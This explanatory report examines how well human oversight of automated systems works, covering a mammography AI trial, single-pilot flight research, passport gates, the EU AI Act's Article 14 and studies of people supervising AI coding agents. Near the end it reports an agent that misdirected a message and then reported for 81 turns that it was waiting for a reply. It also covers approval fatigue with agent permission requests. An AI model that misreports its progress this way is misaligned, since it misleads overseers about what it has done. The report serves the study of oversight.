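Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to test whether the new arrangement was non-inferior, meaning that it did not increase interval cancers by 20% or more, and it narrowly met that standard. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial but not established for screening in general.

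The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and that part would have occurred even if those cancers were harmless. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 instead of 5.0 would still have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%.

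*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the additional cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Invasive interval cancers also fell, from 89 to 75, but Gommers and colleagues present this comparison only as descriptive. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have appeared later or not at all, and results from later screening rounds could help to show which.

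The trial also removed the second reader from most scans and gave the remaining reader help from AI at the same time, so its results support the combination but don't show that second readers contribute nothing. Separating the two effects would have required a group with one reader and no AI.

The trial also does not show that low-scoring scans can go unread. In *Performance across different versions*, the older version of a commercial AI model gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. About one in eight had a lower score, and nobody would have looked for them in a system like alarm-only X-ray viewing. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, so a programme that updates its software may get better results than the trial did, but it will no longer be using exactly what the trial tested.

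Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, went further by testing AI alone as well as AI with one radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that both found about as many cancers as two radiologists. These are detection rates, so they don't show what happened to interval cancers. Jessie Gommers, lead author of the MASAI results, drew a more limited conclusion in AJMC, that those results could justify using AI to reduce radiologists' workloads and give them time for other clinical tasks.

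### One pilot during the cruise

Large airliners have two pilots at the controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied whether one would be enough, either for the whole flight or only during the cruise, while the other pilot rests. Airlines now put extra pilots on long flights so that everyone can rest, and the cruise-only arrangement could allow them to carry fewer. EASA required that flights remain at least as safe as they are today.

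*Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for EASA, assessed the risks of flying airliners with one pilot at the controls. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025), the research concluded that with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot was as safe as two. The hazards included the pilot becoming incapacitated, tired or drowsy, and having no colleague to cross-check decisions. The conclusion also covered flights with one pilot at the controls only during cruise, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

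The second pilot therefore checks the first and can also take over. A pilot resting elsewhere in the aircraft can still take over, but may arrive too late. The captain of Air France 447 returned from his rest only when the aircraft was already falling. But that flight had two pilots at the controls, so a second pilot is not always enough.

EASA based its conclusion on a risk assessment because airlines have not flown passengers this way, so there is no accident record to study. It would be hard to settle the question with a trial. By the 3/n rule, a million flights without a fatal accident would show only that the rate was probably below three in a million, which is weak reassurance when fatal airline accidents are so rare.

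EASA could still change its decision, although headlines said it had ruled out single-pilot flying. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that, before it reconsiders, EASA wants cockpit systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and provide automatic backups. EASA had already moved its target date for a decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

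Pilots' organisations welcomed the result. The European Cockpit Association told FLYER that the key finding "could not be clearer". In a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots acknowledged that the result was "not a final verdict" but warned against compromising safety for commercial convenience. These organisations' members have jobs to protect, though this doesn't weaken the researchers' finding. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) predicted that Airbus would continue its research.

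### What separates the cases

Only the Swedish trial measured both the saving and the effect on safety.

| Case | Human check removed | Saving | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| British border | Some chip, fingerprint and watchlist checks | Shorter queues, by an unknown amount | Refusals fell by 21% at Heathrow, cause unknown |
| CLEAR | Most TSA document checks for members | Shorter waits for members | Known incidents, but no failure rate |
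| MASAI | Second reader for about 90% of scans | 44% of screen-reading work | Interval cancers 12% lower, but possibly up to 18% higher |
| One pilot in cruise | None yet | None yet | Risk assessment could not demonstrate equal safety |

This doesn't show that relaxing border checks did more harm than using a single reader, because nobody measured the harm at the border, and it may have been slight. Harm is also easier to measure in hospitals, because most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. MASAI's control group had about 93 interval cancers among 53,000 women. In the previous section's example, where one traveller in 100,000 is an impostor and the machine misses 1% of them, the machine would have to check about 930 million travellers to miss 93 impostors. That is almost nine years of air arrivals at Britain's 2013 level, and the agency would still have to discover all 93 impostors.

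Officers can use random checks to estimate how many people relaxed checks miss. In January 2011, Britain's Security Minister suggested that officers continue to make random checks on low-risk travellers, but the agency never worked out how. If officers had fully checked a random 5% of this group and found ten people they should refuse, they could have estimated that there were about 190 more among the other 95%. Most travellers would still have got through faster.

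It also matters which cases still get human attention. MASAI kept two readers for the scans most likely to show cancer and one for all the others. Heathrow did almost the opposite, suspending fingerprint checks at times when high-risk flights were arriving. CLEAR sent its difficult cases to people, but they could enrol a customer whom the software had flagged, and even passport officers often make mistakes when comparing faces.

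An organisation that removes a check may need to bring it back. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that MASAI's researchers examined detection partway through the trial, after the first 80,033 women, and found no sign that it had fallen. The British agency could restore full checks with a single order, but it had already cut staff, and passengers waited in long queues while it found more. It had too few officers for a sudden rise in work, just as Waymo had too few remote agents during the power cut. A screening programme that trained fewer radiologists because it needed fewer readings could face the same shortage, and new radiologists take years to train.

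## Do rules that require human oversight of AI match what people can do?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including systems for assessing asylum claims and for recognising faces at a distance. The requirement is useful only if people can do what the law expects of them.

### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

The European Commission's online copy of *Article 14* shows the provision as it stood in July 2026. Its first paragraph requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit those risks and how independently the system acts. The provider can build them into the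 system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table pairs each ability with a finding from earlier sections.

| The overseer must be able to | How people have performed |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | In a flight simulation, about half of the people who also had to steer and manage fuel missed the automation's only failure |
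| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice | People who had learned about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions but overlooked just as many unreported events |
| Interpret the output correctly | Similarity scores slightly helped some people match faces, but graded alarms made some X-ray searchers worse |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | People matching faces rejected so many correct verdicts that they did worse than the system alone |
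| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Uber's operator in Tempe looked up about a second before the car hit the pedestrian |

These findings show that giving people a power or a warning does not ensure that they will use it well, but not that the abilities are impossible to acquire. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, limit the length of a shift, or require a test of the person and the machine together. It also treats every override alike, although an officer who can release people a machine has stopped may let through more impostors than the machine would alone.

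European standards that could make the requirement more concrete are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delay as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the regulation as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

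The regulation also loosened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

### Two people for an identification, but perhaps not at the border

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their faces, voices or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under the Act's explanatory text, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and automatic logs may be enough to record their checks.

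Because both people must agree, the rule mainly protects those whom the system wrongly identifies. If each verifier accepted 14% of false matches, as the passport officers in White's study did, the pair would accept about 2% if their mistakes were unrelated, and up to 14% otherwise. The true rate could be closer to 14%, because the system has already selected somebody who resembles the person in the database, and both verifiers know that it found a match. The word "separately" rules out a joint decision, but the rule does not explicitly require one verifier to be unaware of the other's answer.

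The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the uses in which a false identification could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

Passport gates may fall outside the two-person rule for a different reason. The relevant part of the Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that someone is who they claim to be. A gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photograph on their own passport does this. The European Commission's closest example is a police officer comparing a driver's fingerprint with the one stored on the driver's identity card, which the Commission treats as verification.

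A separate entry in the list covers border control. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* says that live facial recognition at a crossing point is high-risk if it compares camera images with biometric records in connected systems and alerts an operator to a match. The entry excludes travel document checks. None of the examples mentions passport gates, so their status must be inferred. A gate that compares one face with one passport is probably not high-risk, but a gate or walk-through lane that also searches a database of faces probably is. If only the border control entry applies to such a gate or lane, it is subject to the general duties in Article 14 but not the two-person rule.

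Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends more on its purpose than on how hard it is to supervise. Software that detects morphed photographs is high-risk when an authority uses it to decide whether somebody qualifies for a visa, but not when a border post uses it only to verify a passport. The officer sees much the same picture in both cases. These examples are the European Commission's interpretation of the law, published in May in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act does not govern the gates at British airports.

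### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 paper by Ben Green, surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that they all depend on an assumption nobody had properly examined, that people can tell when the algorithm is wrong. He concludes from the evidence that people generally cannot do this reliably, since they follow bad advice and also reject good advice.

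He then argues that an oversight rule that does not work is worse than useless, because it makes a faulty algorithm seem safe and therefore easier for an agency to adopt. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who had the final say, even if that official had no realistic chance of spotting the error.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. Under this rule, a border agency could not count its monitoring officers as a safeguard until it had measured how many impostors they catch after the gates wrongly accept them. Neal's inspectors found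 no such figure for the British gates.

The proposal puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it has weaknesses. Approval could soon be out of date, because an update can change which cases the software gets wrong. Requiring proof only of the new system also favours the old one, which may be worse. Passport officers who accept one false photograph in seven, for example, might also fail such a review.

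Green's evidence also shows how people perform under particular conditions, which organisations can change. The baggage screeners in Huegli's study must have found at least 60% of the ordinary bombs that their software missed, but they found far fewer of those hidden inside electronic devices. Whether people can oversee a machine therefore depends partly on the task.

### Designing the job before assigning it

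In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, 20 researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields argue that oversight can work if organisations design it properly (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which named people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so having an overseer is not enough. The researchers agree with much of Green's diagnosis, including that oversight may be impossible in some situations and that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

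Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseeing single decisions as they happen from watching how the system performs over days or weeks. The second kind of oversight can reveal problems that nobody could see in a single case. Suppose a fault makes a passport gate refuse 7% of honest travellers instead of 5%. An officer at the referrals desk might notice only that the day was somewhat busier. But in a count of 10,000 travellers, refusals would rise from about 500 to 700, while chance would normally move the total by only 20 or so. This count would not reveal an increase in wrongly accepted impostors. An agency could find that increase only by using test cases or rechecking a sample.

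Their paper offers a framework and a template for documenting oversight. These make it easier to compare well-designed oversight with the ordinary kind, but the paper reports no experiment that does so.

In a related proposal, Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. The monitoring officer at Luton who had been at the screens for almost two hours had the power to stop a gate, but may have been too tired to use it well. The four conditions help identify such gaps, but they include no thresholds for fatigue or knowledge, so an employer would still have to measure performance.

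In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people what would help them oversee an AI system. They held workshops with four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science. The experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises, each with 41 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

Many of the experts tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about strategies like concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously. Some focused on the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This may keep a reviewer motivated, but it is a poor way to find errors if the AI makes most of them on difficult answers. The experts wanted a clear role, information about the AI's abilities and reasoning, a chance to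 contribute something meaningful, and contact with both the AI and other overseers.

Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into 12 design considerations, drawing on research into what makes work satisfying. Motivation matters in a job where almost nothing happens, but Article 14 does not mention it. The workshops only collected preferences from 12 people, so they do not show that the resulting designs would help people catch more errors.

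### Supervising an agent that writes software

AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, such as writing and testing software. Article 14 will cover them only in high-risk uses, and ordinary programming is probably not one. Lawmakers evidently expect some agents to be used in high-risk ways, because the 2026 amendment lists agentic AI among the technologies for the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

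In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people supervise a coding agent. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, could all program in Python, though only seven rated themselves as advanced. Each had the agent write six short programs, in two rounds of three. In each round, one program was correct, one had a defect that caused an automatic check to fail, and one had a silent defect that the check missed. Participants had to get a passing result before moving on, but were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

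Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The researchers traced where the others went wrong.

| How far participants got with a silent defect | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from this evidence | 30 |
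| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without going through all these steps. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance. Most participants checked the agent's work, but many of their checks could not have exposed the mistake.

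Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. Of the 43 confidence ratings they gave for silent defects they failed to fix, 34 were 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they took was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they did not. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate successes from failures, so an employer could not easily use them to detect poor oversight. Knowledge of the task seemed to help, as advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people.

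People also improved, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had turned out. They did extra checks about as often as before, but recognised the defect in more of them. This supports telling overseers what they missed, feedback they rarely get in real work. However, practice may explain some of the gain, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

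A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the warning wore off quickly, but stress that they had little data. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so a warning that wore off should have returned them to roughly that rate, not to 9%. Only six people contributed to the low figure, so it may reflect those individuals more than how long caution lasts.

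The experiment had no group that wrote the programs without an agent, so it cannot show whether people make fewer mistakes that way. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant said they did not seem worth much effort. Professional developers working on their own software might check more carefully, but they would also have far more code to check.

### Long records and plausible mistakes

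Rarity cannot explain why these participants missed so many defects, because two-thirds of the agent's programs were wrong at first. An agent can fail far more often than a passport gate or an autopilot. Even one that rarely errs at any single step may often fail at a long task. If each step has a 0.5% chance of introducing an error that nobody corrects, and the errors are independent, about 39% of 100-step tasks will go wrong. Frequent failures should keep an overseer more alert, but only if the overseer finds out about them, and the silent defects were in working code that had passed a check.

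In longer tasks, mistakes also take longer to show. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed the complete records of 95 failed runs by systems in which several AI agents work together. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but the agents seldom acted on it.

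Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent working in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who looked in at the end would have seen an agent waiting for a reply, which is normal. To find the mistake, the supervisor would have had to go back to the point where the agent renamed its account.

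An AI model did the study's detailed analysis. The study included only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents fail or how well people would have spotted the errors. It does show that reviewing only the final result leaves out useful evidence. But reading everything may not be practical. Wang and colleagues left out records longer than 200,000 characters, which would take a person more than two hours to read at an ordinary speed.

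### Permission requests and fading skills

Many AI agents pause to ask the user's permission before taking certain steps. Each request gives the user a definite question to answer, as a referral does for a passport officer, but the requests can come so often that people stop reading them closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They point out that users have to judge each step while keeping track of the agent's plan and pursuing their original goal.

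Developers can count how often users approve these requests, but a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A user who judged every request correctly would approve 99.9% of them, only slightly fewer than a user who approved them all without reading. To tell the two apart, a developer would have to know what share of the harmful requests each user refused.

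Approving requests without reading them can be sensible for the user. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and each takes 30 seconds to understand, a user would spend over eight hours reading to catch one harmful request. This is worthwhile if the agent might delete a company's records, but not if the worst outcome is a file that takes ten minutes to restore. If the agent asked only about steps that are hard to reverse, users would have less to read and each request would be more worth reading, provided the developer can identify those steps in advance.

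Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that using agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Like Bainbridge, they expect people to lose skills they don't practice, in this case gathering evidence and questioning conclusions. People who start out with an agent may never acquire these skills. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if companies train agents on users' responses, careless approvals could reinforce the errors that users failed to notice.

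They want developers to add pauses at important points and build displays that help users regain track of what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and help them keep their skills in the underlying task. These proposals are reasonable, but British border managers had accepted a limit on time at the monitoring screens and then scheduled officers for longer than it allowed.

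The evidence that agents erode skills is still mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw much of it from other kinds of automation, studies of chatbots and users' own accounts. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything. In the experiment, however, people with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects. This is slight evidence against skill erosion, but a comparison of 36 people at one moment cannot rule it out. The experienced users may have started out as better programmers and lost some of their advantage.
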